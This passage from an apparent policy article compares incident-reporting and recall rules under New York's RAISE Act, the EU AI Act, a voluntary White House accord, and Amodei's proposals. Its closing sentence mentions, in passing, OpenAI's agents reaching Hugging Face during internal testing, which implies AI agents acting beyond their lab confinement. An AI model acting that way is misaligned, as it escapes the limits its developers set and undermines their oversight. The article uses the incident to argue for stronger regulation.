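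New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, although developers have had to register since November. It will require large developers to publish their safety measures and to report serious incidents within 72 hours, whereas California usually allows 15 days. The shorter deadline would give the people responsible for other systems a better chance to protect them.

The European Union has wider powers under its AI Act. The developer of a general-purpose model that could cause very widespread harm must evaluate it, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can appoint independent experts to examine a model. If the Commission finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The Act sets no fixed waiting period, and a recall order would not work against open weights.

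On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord goes further than the Californian law in one respect, because the companies promised to have an external auditor, as well as internal controls and a board committee to oversee them. But it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. A company that dismissed its auditor would risk only embarrassment and perhaps Trump's anger.

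Amodei's proposals would fill several of these gaps. Developers would have to assess a new model's risks when they began to train it or use it internally, and regulators could block either step. Developers would also remain liable for harm they caused through carelessness, even if they had complied with every rule. In December 2026, Anthropic's 14-day wait was still only company policy. The EU's power to withdraw models from the market was of limited use when a developer was testing a model in its own laboratory, as OpenAI was when its agents reached Hugging Face.
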